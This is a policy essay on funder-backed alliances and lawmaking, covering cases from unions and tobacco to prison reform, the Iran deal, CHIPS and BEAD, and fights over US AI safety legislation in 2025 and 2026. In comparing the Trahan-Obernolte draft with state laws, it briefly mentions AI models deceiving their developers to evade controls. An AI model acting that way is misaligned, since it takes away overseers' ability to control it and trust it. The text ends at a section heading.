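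| Ploughshares network, 2015 | Ploughshares Fund, about $1.5 million to five of the groups | Analyse and defend the Iran agreement | Congress failed to block it | Press grants embarrassed the fund in 2016 | The groups, but not the agreement |

### The BlueGreen Alliance

The United Steelworkers, North America's largest manufacturing union, and the Sierra Club formed the BlueGreen Alliance in June 2006. They promised to focus on issues with "the greatest potential to unite the American people", according to Plant Services' *USW, Sierra Club ally in support of good jobs* (2006). That was a sensible rule because they disagreed about much else. *The BlueGreen Alliance* (Young, Strand Rangnes et al., 2011) describes the alliance's purpose as increasing the number and quality of jobs in the green economy.

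Member unions, environmental foundations and the federal government have all funded the BlueGreen Alliance, according to InfluenceWatch. In August 2010, a month after the climate bill died in the Senate, the Hewlett Foundation gave the alliance's educational arm $400,000 in general support. Hewlett had also backed the insider strategy on climate. Hewlett Foundation's *BlueGreen Alliance Foundation* (2010) lists building "a blue-collar constituency for global warming solutions" as one of the recipient's central aims. Hewlett Foundation's *BlueGreen Alliance Foundation* (2011) records an additional two-year project grant for a campaign on jobs and infrastructure.

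The Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), a construction workers' union, joined in late 2008. A few months later its president, Terry O'Sullivan, told a green-jobs conference that corporations had for too long forced people to choose between jobs and the earth. His members stood to gain work from both the climate bill and the government's recovery spending. Laskow notes in *Labor Pains, Evergreen* that by January 2012 the bill had failed and the recovery money had run out.

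LIUNA and other unions still stood to gain work from the Keystone XL pipeline, which was to carry oil from the Canadian tar sands to American refineries. The pipeline company had signed an agreement with them covering the construction jobs. In Senate testimony, LIUNA promised "millions of hours of work" from the project when about 700,000 construction workers were unemployed. If its members got just one million of those hours at $30 each, they would earn $30 million, or 75 times Hewlett's 2010 grant.

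President Obama refused the pipeline a permit on January 18, 2012, and LIUNA left the alliance two days later. O'Sullivan called the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council "job killers" and said the divide among unions was "as deep and wide as the Grand Canyon" (LIUNA, 2012). InfluenceWatch attributes the departure to the alliance's opposition to the pipeline, but the union blamed only some of the alliance's members in its statement. If the union's account is right, an agreement to avoid divisive subjects inside the alliance was not enough to keep LIUNA in, because members were still fighting each other outside it.

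The unions continued to disagree about the pipeline. The transit workers strongly opposed it, while the Teamsters and the electrical workers supported it. In February 2013 the AFL-CIO passed a resolution that stopped short of endorsing the pipeline outright, but LAWCHA's *The AFL-CIO and Keystone XL Pipeline* (2013), a post by labor historians, judged that the resolution was probably good enough for the pipeline's supporters.

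LIUNA's exit doesn't seem to have deterred Hewlett. Ten months later it gave $1.23 million in general support, three times its 2010 grant. Hewlett Foundation's *BlueGreen Alliance Foundation* (2012) still listed ten unions and four environmental groups, with 14 million members in total. Hewlett's later entries show further general support of $220,000 in 2013, $300,000 in 2014 and $600,000 in 2015. The 2015 entry also mentions plans to promote clean energy in states that had to comply with new federal limits on power stations, so Hewlett and the alliance shared an idea of what even general support was for.

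The alliance's clearest success, the wage conditions in the Inflation Reduction Act, came 16 years after the alliance was founded and ten years after the walkout. A funder judging the alliance in 2012 would have seen a failed climate bill and a furious former member. Nobody seems to have worked out how much the foundations' money achieved beyond what the unions' money would have achieved alone.

### The tobacco industry's allies

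Cigarette companies paid for alliances well before health foundations did. By the 1980s few legislators trusted them, and they faced serious threats from higher cigarette taxes and indoor smoking bans. In 1984 their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, set up and financed a committee with five unions. Only one, the bakery and tobacco workers' union, had many members in the tobacco industry. In the other four, including the carpenters and the machinists, fewer than one member in 200 worked in it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Women, Blacks Courted* (1988).

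The institute looked for arguments that its partners could make sincerely. Unions could object that cigarette taxes cost the poor a larger share of their income, or that an employer who banned smoking might be avoiding the expense of proper ventilation. The Coalition of Labor Union Women took at least $221,500 from the industry between 1988 and the mid-1990s. Some of this money paid for recruitment brochures, conferences and a reproductive rights project, none of them related to tobacco. In return, the coalition put its name to a workplace safety handbook and a tax study that the institute and its public relations firm had helped to write.

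The coalition might have taken the same positions anyway, since the AFL-CIO already opposed both kinds of measure. That explanation fits two other organisations, of Black and Latino trade unionists, less well, because they had taken no position on taxes or smoke-free workplaces before they passed resolutions supporting the industry on both.

UCSF (2002) reported from the tobacco industry's internal documents that more than 60 African American organisations had received its money. Much of the industry's money was not given in exchange for a particular statement. The National Women's Political Caucus got $130,000 in 1987 and rarely took positions on smoking. But the Los Angeles Times quoted critics who thought the companies were paying for silence, because a group with many causes to choose from would avoid one that put its income at risk.

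The industry counted 468 unfavourable bills in state legislatures in 1986, of which 54 passed. Most bills fail with or without tobacco money, so the low pass rate is weak evidence of the industry's success. The industry also lost union support when a union's own members had a strong interest on the other side. Flight attendants, who worked in the smoke, supported a ban on smoking in aircraft. The AFL-CIO stayed neutral, and in 1987 Congress banned smoking on flights of two hours or less. Levenstein, Delaurier and colleagues (2005) found in *Labor and the Tobacco Institute's Labor Management Committee in New York State* that the industry worked with New York unions from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, but most of the state's labor movement had changed sides by the end of the 1990s.

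### SmokeLess States

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder, spent nearly $700 million fighting tobacco between 1991 and 2009. Its biggest programme, SmokeLess States, began in 1993 with $10 million and eventually paid 48 statewide coalitions and two others. Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a review of the foundation's evaluations, gives the programme's total as $88 million, $99 million and $104 million in different places. Each total works out to about $2 million per coalition, spread over up to ten years.

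The first coalitions could teach, treat smokers or campaign, but from 2000 they could work only on policy, which meant higher tobacco taxes, smoke-free buildings and insurance cover for people trying to quit. They also had to raise matching money elsewhere, because the foundation could not pay for lobbying. The foundation's grant could pay for an organiser or a study, and money from, say, the state's cancer society could pay for the lobbyist. The matching requirement also tested whether anyone else wanted the coalition enough to fund it. Smaller groups could apply for up to $200,000 over 12 months to build their capacity, according to *SmokeLess States*, a conference summary of the new terms.

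Cigarette taxes rose in 35 of the states with coalitions, by an average of 51 cents a pack, and ten states passed laws on indoor smoking. Eight coalitions also blocked bills that would have stopped towns from passing stricter rules than the state's. AI companies now want Congress to impose a similar limit on states.

It is hard to tell how much of this the foundation caused. *Tracking Tobacco Legislation* (Tworek, Sandoval and Chaloupka, 2010) describes how evaluators tracked news coverage, bills and the strength of each state's tobacco control. The evaluators found that support for the coalitions was associated with more legislative activity, higher taxes and stronger indoor-air laws. But a later independent assessment could connect the foundation's grants only to the general rise in the number of laws, not to particular laws. According to the National Academies, every state had some federal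 money for tobacco control by the mid-1990s, so there was no clean comparison group. Many states were also short of revenue after the 2001 recession, which gave them another reason to tax cigarettes.

The assessors concluded that nobody could fairly divide the credit among the funders and campaigners, as the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) acknowledges. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco* adds that smoking had been falling fairly steadily since the 1960s.

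The foundation's spending could have been worthwhile even if it deserves only a small share of the credit. Chaloupka (2011) used a simulation model to estimate that tobacco taxes, price rises and smoke-free laws adopted since 1993 would prevent about 2.1 million deaths by 2063. If the foundation deserves credit for one percent of those, it paid roughly $33,000 per death prevented. Economists had already measured how much a tax rise reduces smoking. AI safety funders can't yet do a similar calculation because nobody knows how much a law on testing AI models reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

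The foundation started to wind down its tobacco work in 2003, and the coalitions it had paid for tended to fade once the money stopped. The laws stayed, though inflation erodes a cigarette tax set in cents per pack. States have not taken over much of the cost of prevention. They will spend $728.6 million on it this year, 22 percent of what federal health experts recommend, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026). But in the tobacco-growing states, Fallin and Glantz found long-standing coalitions that had grown out of research projects of the National Cancer Institute, a federal agency.

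### Health groups, minorities and unions

SmokeLess States is weaker evidence about cross-movement grants than its size suggests, because many of its coalitions were based at the cancer, heart and lung associations, which already agreed that smoking was the problem. Even so, the foundation divided the movement. In 1996 it gave $20 million to create a national centre against youth smoking, which then took part in talks with the industry over a legal settlement. Many campaigners opposed any negotiation. The proposed settlement failed in the Senate, and a weaker one followed in 1998. Critics blamed the centre for negotiating with the industry, and the foundation lost goodwill among people who shared its goal.

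The foundation went further outside the movement with Tobacco Policy Change, a programme that spent about $12 million from 2004. It worked with organisations experienced in advocacy and community building to reach poor people, racial minorities, tribal nations and gay and transgender people in 33 states (Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, 2012). Evaluators credited 21 grantees with helping to bring in smoke-free laws, but gave little detail on how they helped.

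CCHE's *RWJF catalyzes progress toward a more equitable commercial tobacco control movement* (2025), a mid-course assessment of the foundation's current strategy, suggests that the difficulties persist. It found that community groups had brought new perspectives and made national organisations more aware of their concerns. But small groups were still at a disadvantage in getting money and deciding how to use it, and their communities often had more immediate worries than tobacco. An AI safety funder should expect similar problems when working with a tenants' group or a rural church.

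*A decade of work on organized labor and tobacco control* (2007) recounts that for years health campaigners had rarely formed coalitions with unions. Around 2001 the American Legacy Foundation, created with money from the tobacco settlement, gave $1.6 million to a consortium of unions and tobacco control groups (*COLT Enters the Tobacco Wars*, Oncology NEWS International). The consortium planned to do research and to reach young workers through union apprenticeships (*Consortium to Fight Smoking Among Lower-Wage Workers*, California Healthline). The project gave unions something to offer their members, who smoked more than office workers did.

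In Massachusetts, unions helped pass smoking bans in Boston, Cambridge and Somerville, and the state AFL-CIO then worked for a statewide law. Kelder and DeLaurier call the unions "instrumental" in the city bans, but Kelder had an interest in the result because he worked for a network set up to connect unions with tobacco control.

The health foundations mostly paid allies to work on tobacco, while the tobacco industry also funded its allies' own priorities. That probably made the industry a better partner in some ways, and a funder could do the same openly, without the industry's secrecy. But by the time health campaigners offered unions serious help, the evidence on second-hand smoke had become much stronger and the industry was losing the unions' support anyway, so we can't infer from the unions' change of sides how much the grants achieved.

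### The Coalition for Public Safety

In February 2015, Koch Industries and the Arnold, Ford and MacArthur foundations announced a coalition to reduce imprisonment, with about $5 million to start. The conservative groups FreedomWorks and Americans for Tax Reform joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The groups agreed to campaign together on sentencing, prisons and help for people leaving prison. They were still free to oppose each other on everything else, and they did so.

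The funders had not created this agreement. Texas had decided in 2007 to expand treatment and supervision instead of building more prisons, and in 2010 a conservative think tank there began promoting the idea to Republicans elsewhere. In *Prison Break* (2016), the political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles argue that conservatives came to support shrinking prisons because people they trusted on their own side persuaded them it was a conservative cause. A liberal foundation could help pay for that persuasion but couldn't have done it itself.

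The coalition supported a bill to shorten some federal sentences. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 15 to 5 in October 2015, but the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, never brought it to the floor. Meanwhile the allies had fallen out over a proposal, backed by Koch and many House Republicans, to require prosecutors to prove criminal intent in more federal cases. The Obama administration and many progressives thought this would protect companies that polluted or cheated their customers.

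A narrower bill passed the House in May 2018 by 360 votes to 59. It dealt with conditions and programmes inside prisons but did not change sentencing, so the ACLU and several civil rights groups opposed it, while Koch's network supported it. Senators from both parties insisted that it also shorten sentences for some drug crimes. The resulting First Step Act passed the Senate by 87 to 12, and President Trump signed it that December. In July 2019 the government released about 3,100 people early under a provision on credit for good behaviour. The law applies only to the federal system, which holds about one in eight American prisoners.

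The coalition as an organisation probably had little to do with the final deal. Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, whose father had served time in federal prison, did much of the persuading in the White House. The 2015 partners mattered more individually, since conservative groups could reassure Republicans and the ACLU could hold out for sentencing changes. If the ACLU's opposition to the House bill helped bring about those changes, it made the law better from the liberal funders' point of view. Nobody has established how many votes any of this changed. The law has lasted, though some Republicans, including Ron DeSantis during his 2023 presidential campaign, have called for its repeal.

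### The Ploughshares Fund and Iran

The Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works against nuclear weapons, paid existing organisations to study and support a nuclear agreement with Iran. The Associated Press reported in May 2016 that the fund's 2015 grants included $576,500 to J Street, a liberal Jewish group, more than $281,000 to the National Iranian American Council, and $282,500 to the Arms Control Association. Two think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council, got $225,000 and $182,500. Some of this money paid for other nuclear work. The experts could explain the inspections, and J Street could tell Democrats that many Jewish voters supported the agreement.

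The network needed only 41 senators on its side. Under a law passed in May 2015, Congress could block the agreement by passing a resolution against it, but the resolution needed 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster. That September, 58 senators voted to proceed, and 42 Democrats and allied independents voted against. The opponents of the agreement, led by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, had planned to spend at least $20 million on advertising. The network may have helped keep the 42 together, but so did party loyalty and intense lobbying by the White House.

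The controversy began the next spring, when Ben Rhodes, an adviser to Obama, described to the *New York Times Magazine* how the administration had created an "echo chamber" of supportive experts and named Ploughshares among the outside groups it had used. The Associated Press report came out two weeks later and also covered a $100,000 grant to National Public Radio (NPR) for reporting on the agreement and related subjects. NPR denied that the money had influenced its coverage. The controversy hurt Ploughshares' reputation somewhat, but it didn't lose the agreement any votes in Congress because the agreement was already in force.

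In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement. He didn't need Congress's approval because the agreement was neither a treaty nor a law. A treaty would have needed the votes of 67 senators. Obama's side was 25 short, and it's hard to imagine anything Ploughshares could have funded that would have won them over. Trump didn't need Congress to cancel Biden's executive order on AI either.

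### What the cases share, and which ones are missing

In all four alliances, the funders mostly paid people to act on something they already believed. The tobacco industry came closest to buying new positions, but it still needed an argument that suited its allies. The worst disputes were over things one partner could hardly give up, such as building work for LIUNA or shorter sentences for the civil rights groups. This fits the Advocacy Coalition Framework's account of how alliances split. Splits rarely ended the cooperation, though. The BlueGreen Alliance lost a large union and carried on, and the groups that had disagreed about criminal justice in 2015 still helped to pass a law three years later.

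Most of these victories also owed a great deal to a president, a federal agency or a legislature that needed money. No study of the four cases isolates the effect of the grants. The cases suggest that foundations can pay for a useful alliance, but they don't show how often such alliances succeed.

The well-known cases are a poor guide to the odds of success, because people tend to write about alliances that won something or caused a scandal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foundations pay for 100 alliances and 20 get a law passed. If historians and journalists write about 15 of the successes and only four of the failures, 15 of the 19 well-known cases, or 79 percent, will be successes. A donor who relies on those cases will think the odds are about four times as good as they are. Scandals bias the record in the other direction. The Sierra Club's dealings with its donors and the Garland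 Fund's grants to the NAACP are well known partly because critics think the money changed what the recipients did.

Funders may also choose campaigns that are already likely to succeed, as groups do when they join coalitions. Conservatives had been turning against long prison sentences for years before the Coalition for Public Safety existed, and Ploughshares concentrated on Iran when a president wanted a nuclear agreement.

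SmokeLess States is the best guard against counting only successes, because it covered nearly every state and its evaluators also reported the disappointments. It funded 50 coalitions generously for up to ten years, but only ten states passed indoor smoking bans. Tobacco taxes rose in 35 states, but they also raised revenue, which legislators like whatever they think of smoking. A law on dangerous AI models would cost money to enforce and raise very little, so its chances are probably closer to those of the smoking bans.

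## Do broad coalitions overload the laws they pass?

A coalition can also win a law that then works badly. In *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*, a New York Times column, Klein (2023) argued that American progressives often cause this by adding so many worthwhile requirements to a public project, like toppings on a bagel, that it becomes slow, expensive or impossible. A broad alliance might seem especially prone to this, since each member has its own requests and little reason to object to the others'.

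Klein's complaint is that requirements add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten requirements each add 3 percent to the cost of a block of flats. Together they add 34 percent, so a budget that would have paid for 100 flats pays for 74. If ten offices must also approve the project, and each has a 95 percent chance of doing so on time, the project has a 60 percent chance of staying on schedule.

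### Flats in San Francisco

Klein's first example was Tahanan, a building of 145 studio flats for people who had been homeless for a long time. It took three years and cost less than $400,000 per flat. Affordable housing in San Francisco typically took six years or more and cost $600,000 to $700,000 per flat. The same money would have paid for about 89 flats at $650,000 each.

A $50 million grant from Charles and Helen Schwab let the developers avoid the rules that come with public money. One rule favours contractors with annual revenue below $7 million. It helps small businesses, but it steers projects away from larger firms that are good at finishing on time and leaves a few small contractors with too many jobs. The developers estimated that requirements like this could add six to nine months and millions of dollars. The city also does its own disability review, on top of federal law. If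 inspectors find at the end that every door threshold is two centimetres off, residents may have to wait months to move in, and a missed financing deadline might cost another $2 million.

One building isn't enough to tell how much of the saving came from avoiding these rules, because a 2017 state law had already let Tahanan skip much of the local planning process, and all its flats above the ground floor were made in a factory. The factory's workers were unionised, but some local construction unions were still furious. The developers decided not to use factory-built flats in their next project because the political fight was too hard, which is a clear case of an organised group's demand making housing slower and more expensive.

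### Subsidies for chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered $39 billion to companies that built semiconductor factories in the United States. Its main purpose was national security, because nearly all the most advanced chips came from Taiwan. In February 2023 the Commerce Department asked applicants for, among other things, plans to provide child care, recruit disadvantaged workers, use small and minority-owned suppliers, and protect the climate. It also encouraged agreements with construction unions.

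Klein doubted that the programme could afford all this. The Taiwanese company TSMC was building a factory in Arizona that might cost four times as much as one in Taiwan. The economist Adam Ozimek told him that a government can rescue an overpriced highway by spending more, but that building a globally competitive industry is closer to pass or fail. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, replied that hardly any construction workers were unemployed, so companies would have to recruit women, and many of them would need child care.

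Three officials who ran the programme later discussed the criticism in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* They had awarded $34 billion in less than two and a half years. Mike Schmidt, the director, spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies, including about 30 minutes on child care. The child-care requirement applied only to awards above $150 million, as The 19th (2024) reported, and Micron, which was to receive $6.1 billion, was already building a centre for 124 children opposite its Idaho headquarters. Companies had to submit plans that met a minimum standard, but beyond that the officials could decide how much weight to give each plan.

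The officials spent most of their time on how much to pay, when to pay it, and who would bear the risk. Companies also had reasons for delay. When Microchip applied for a subsidy, chipmakers expected a shortage of factories, but a year later they had too many, according to DigiTimes.

Two older laws did cause trouble. The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay the local prevailing wage. If a company accepted money for a half-built factory, it had to check what every contractor had already paid its workers, which could mean tracing 20,000 who had left. Projects also risked lawsuits under federal environmental law until Congress exempted most of them. Schmidt thinks the main danger is requirements that another department or a court controls, because the people running a programme can't relax them.

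These officials were judging their own work, and a company that found the conditions too burdensome might never have applied. But the makers of the most advanced chips asked for at least $70 billion and got about $25 billion, so the conditions clearly didn't deter them from applying. They may have asked for more money to cover the cost of complying.

The factories are going ahead, so the programme is a poor example of good intentions causing failure. TSMC's planned American investment reached $265 billion in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). President Trump was due to speak at the groundbreaking for another of its Arizona plants on December 4 (PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026)). The subsidies don't explain all of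 this investment, since the department credits the latest increase to a trade deal with Taiwan, and demand for AI chips must have helped too.

### Rural broadband

Klein and the journalist Derek Thompson extended the argument in their book *Abundance* (2025). They think homes, clean energy and public transport have become too hard to build, largely because of obstacles that liberal governments created. 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted*, which features an interview with Klein, describes a plan for nearly 500 flats on a San Francisco parking lot. City planners spent more than 500 days on a preliminary review that produced only a list of the studies and permits the developers would need.

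While promoting the book, Klein told the comedian Jon Stewart about the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD). Congress gave the programme $42 billion in November 2021 to bring fast internet to places that lacked it, but more than three years later it had not connected any homes. Klein blamed a 14-stage approval process, which he said the Biden administration had wanted. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *BEAD and the cost of conditions* makes a similar case from the free-market right, faulting conditions about labor, climate, prices and fibre-optic cable that went beyond what Congress had required.

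Providers received their first money in February 2026, 51 months after the law passed. The federal government spent about the first 19 months mapping who lacked broadband and dividing the money among the states. States then had about 19 months to finish designing their programmes before Trump took office, and three had final approval by then. His administration froze the money and in June 2025 made every state redo its plan. GAO's *Broadband Deployment* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the three states waited roughly another year for a second approval. Conditions that progressive groups wanted could have slowed the states' planning, but they don't explain the wait for the map.

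Washington Monthly's *The Broadband Story Abundance Liberals Like Ezra Klein Got Wrong* (2025) is the fullest reply to Klein and draws on interviews with nearly two dozen officials and experts. The White House had wanted to run the programme from Washington, but senators insisted on 56 separate state and territorial programmes and on waiting for the new map. The conditions were often easy to meet. A state could satisfy the condition on minority-owned businesses by advertising through a local chamber of commerce, and the climate rule was about cables surviving storms. An adviser to several states said designing the networks was "easily 90 percent" of the work.

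Before the Washington Monthly's article came out, Klein had conceded that Republicans insisted on parts of the process. But he had also quoted an unnamed official who said he had spent 40 to 50 percent of his time on internal requirements he thought irrelevant. Stelzig, a former manager of the programme, defends it in *Explaining BEAD, Broadband Abundance?* and also traces the timetable to the bipartisan law. Neither source is neutral, since Stelzig was defending his own work and the magazine's editors blame corporate monopolies for much of what Klein blames on procedure. The Free State Foundation's *A Revisionist History of the BEAD Program Ignores Congressional Intent* (2025) calls the magazine's explanation unsupported.

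Some requirements did cost money, including environmental and historical studies and rules on buying American materials, according to Route Fifty's *Rural-focused $42B Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program becomes operational* (2026). After the redesign dropped several conditions, including the preference for fibre, states planned to spend about $21 billion less on building networks. Part of the saving may have come from a fall in the number of eligible locations, which has dropped by more than half since 2022, according to *Phase II Indicators and Methods for the Assessment of BEAD Implementation* (2026). Part also came from using more wireless and satellite connections, which critics think will be too slow for future needs.

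A faster programme isn't always better. In 2020 the federal government auctioned rural broadband subsidies without requiring much proof that the winners could deliver. Companies have since defaulted on 38 percent of the money, leaving nearly two million homes and businesses without the promised service. Consumer groups supported a slower process for BEAD partly to avoid similar defaults.

### What conditions can buy

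A condition may be necessary for a law to pass. Nayak argues in *Why Prevailing Wages Matter for Abundance* that unions help build political support for large public investments and expect good jobs in return. This could justify the CHIPS Act's wage rule, because Congress wrote it into the law. It's a weaker defence of the child care rule, which the Commerce Department added seven months after the vote. Congress had asked only for a plan to find and train workers.

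Nayak, a former Labor Department official, also thinks the wage rules cost less than critics suppose. He cites a review in which 18 of 20 studies found no significant effect on construction costs. Wages and benefits make up about 23 percent of the cost of a building, so a 10 percent pay rise would increase that cost by about 2.3 percent, even if better-paid workers were no more productive. He defends the rule about past wages because without it a company could start building early and claim the subsidy later to avoid paying the full rate. He would reduce the paperwork with a central compliance system, which the Energy Department has already used.

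Conditions may also prevent opposition later. Nayak points out that construction unions now defend data centres against local critics and support faster permits. But wage rules didn't stop Congress from ending many of the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits. Conditions can also provoke opposition. When the Trump administration froze the broadband money, the new commerce secretary blamed "woke mandates" and red tape. If the Washington Monthly is right that those mandates were light, progressive groups gained little from them and gave their opponents something to attack.

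Klein thinks reformers can refuse some of an ally's demands without losing the ally. In a later column, *I want a 'liberalism that builds.' What's wrong with that?* (Star Tribune), he argued that demands are usually negotiable. For example, Berkeley was the first American city to reserve neighbourhoods for single-family houses, but it voted in 2021 to end the practice after its liberal residents came to see it as a way of excluding people.

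### Three ways to do harm

Extra demands can stop a bill from passing, burden the law once it takes effect, or displace its original aim. Fixing one of these problems can cause another.

An ally's demand sinks a bill when it loses more votes than the ally brings. In the broadband negotiations, the White House wanted every subsidised network to offer poor customers a plan for $30 a month. Republicans objected, so the negotiators let each state define "low-cost" and barred the federal government from regulating prices. That compromise helped the bill pass but slowed the law's implementation, because federal officials and several states then argued over the definition, in Virginia's case for more than a year.

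Displacement is harder to notice because the law may pass and run smoothly. President Biden first proposed spending $100 billion on broadband, overriding state laws that block city-owned networks, and giving public and cooperative networks priority for subsidies. Senators cut the subsidy programme to $42 billion and dropped the other two proposals. They also set a speed standard that wireless and satellite companies could meet. These changes mostly suited the existing internet companies, so opponents' demands can displace a law's aims as easily as allies' demands can.

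The government can also overload a law years after the vote by attaching new conditions to its funding. In 2026 the Commerce Department offered seven companies $874 million from the CHIPS Act in exchange for shares (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). When the government took 10 percent of Intel in 2025, Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of the act, had objected that the law was never meant for that. California accepted $1.4 billion in broadband money although consumer advocates feared that new federal conditions would in effect cancel its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some content (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

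People also disagree about which demands are extras. Biden's officials thought the purpose of the broadband programme was to build lasting fibre networks, while the Competitive Enterprise Institute listed the preference for fibre among the programme's burdens. Similarly, a union might regard tests for dangerous AI models as an extra in a bill about workplace surveillance.

### Why a safety rule is less exposed

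A spending programme usually has a fixed budget, and it needs companies to apply voluntarily. Every condition that raises costs reduces what the budget can buy, and a company that dislikes the conditions can build in another country or not at all. The government often can't pay until the applicant has met every condition, so the slowest one to meet delays payment.

A law that requires AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities works differently, because the companies can't decline to take part and they pay most of the costs. If unions add protection for whistleblowers and parents add a right to sue, testing can begin before either provision is ready. A chip factory that opens a year late is a loss to the programme that paid for it, but an AI safety funder may want a model to stay unreleased until it passes its tests.

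The advantage shrinks if the law requires a licence, because a company can't act until it is approved, and each condition for the licence can delay approval. It also shrinks if one small agency has to enforce everything. Suppose Congress pays for 60 inspectors to check dangerous models, then has them inspect hiring software and children's chatbots as well, with no extra money. If they divide their time equally among the three, the dangerous models get the equivalent of 20 inspectors.

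Coalition members' demands can still sink a safety bill or divert it from its aim, and critics already accuse AI coalitions of both. Legislators could give each part of the law its own budget, staff and deadlines so that the other provisions don't slow the safety tests. But separate parts are also easier for a committee to drop in negotiations.

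## Have alliances helped or hurt AI safety legislation?

The best evidence that broad alliances help is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on July 1, 2025, to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Unions, children's groups, musicians, Republican governors and AI safety groups had opposed the moratorium. Critics of such alliances cite June 2026, when much of the same coalition opposed a bill that offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding some state laws.

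### The vote against the moratorium

The House had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made compliance with the ban a condition of extra federal broadband funding, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. The budget bill needed only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republican votes would be enough to remove it.

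The allies could press Republicans from several directions. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their power to protect their citizens, as Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts. The House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Demand Progress, a technology policy group, organised more than 140 civil society groups against it. The president of the Teamsters union, Sean O'Brien, called the moratorium "a disaster for communities and working people", the Dallas Express reported. A petition publicised in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* gave senators a sign that voters cared.

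The musicians mattered mainly because of Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where the country music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, a state law against using AI to copy artists' voices without their consent. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and included language meant to protect children and the ELVIS Act. Cruz later said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

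That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, found that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. Advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Meanwhile Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis were telling Bannon's audience to call the Senate. Davis told The Verge, in a report that TechYes reposted, that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Blackburn withdrew from the deal late on Monday. Cruz then gave up and endorsed the amendment to remove the moratorium, so the final margin is a poor measure of how close the fight had been.

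People disagree about who deserves the credit. Transformer gives much of it to AI safety groups, naming LawAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the youth-led group Encode. Republican staffers told The Verge that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Cruz blamed a long list of opponents that included China and the leader of a teachers' union. The first two accounts can both be partly true, since the analysis gave Blackburn a reason to change her mind and the calls put political pressure on her to do so.

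AI safety money played a part by helping to pay for some of the groups that did the analysis and coordination. Encode lists the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, along with several foundations that have other priorities. But there is no sign that AI safety funders paid Bannon, Davis, the Teamsters or the governors. FLI's 14 outreach grants came too late to matter, because FLI didn't plan to choose the recipients until that June.

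The allies who opposed the AI moratorium weren't campaigning about catastrophe. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, wrote that the decisive opposition seemed to have "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about". Their opposition still helped his cause, because California and New York later passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The moratorium would have discouraged or blocked those laws.

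This campaign, however, aimed to block the moratorium, and blocking a measure suits a mixed coalition because its members don't have to agree on what any AI law should contain. A governor could join because he was worried about state power, and a singer because she was worried about her voice.

### The Trahan-Obernolte draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though states could have regulated how companies and people used them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of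 state laws* (2026).

The draft federal rules resembled California's and New York's but were stronger in some ways and weaker in others. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, found that developers would have had to treat some events as critical incidents even if nobody was hurt. But the draft's definition of a critical incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws cover.

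Anton Leicht, the commentator who had warned against a popular AI safety movement, liked the draft. In *The Flood*, he argues that the draft's safety gains were real and that AI safety groups should have found the choice difficult. Instead, the most prominent ones rejected it. He thinks they had bet that waiting would get them a better deal and that they needed the alliance that had defeated the moratorium. Most of that alliance's members, such as unions, child-safety groups and populists, "would never go for a deal" that gave up state laws in return for narrow safety rules, so an AI safety group that accepted one would lose its allies.

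Leicht concedes that neither bet was unreasonable and that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries more about the next politician who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or jobs. After seeing what happened to Trahan, that politician might avoid AI policy.

Trahan faced a six-figure advertising campaign in her own district. ARI paid for two advertisements, which Keller describes with some disgust in *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle*. One cut from footage of 1960s civil rights demonstrations to a claim that Trahan was siding with "AI oligarchs". The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots linked to a suicide and a school shooting. Neither dealt with the draft's rules on catastrophic risk.

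### Were the allies the reason?

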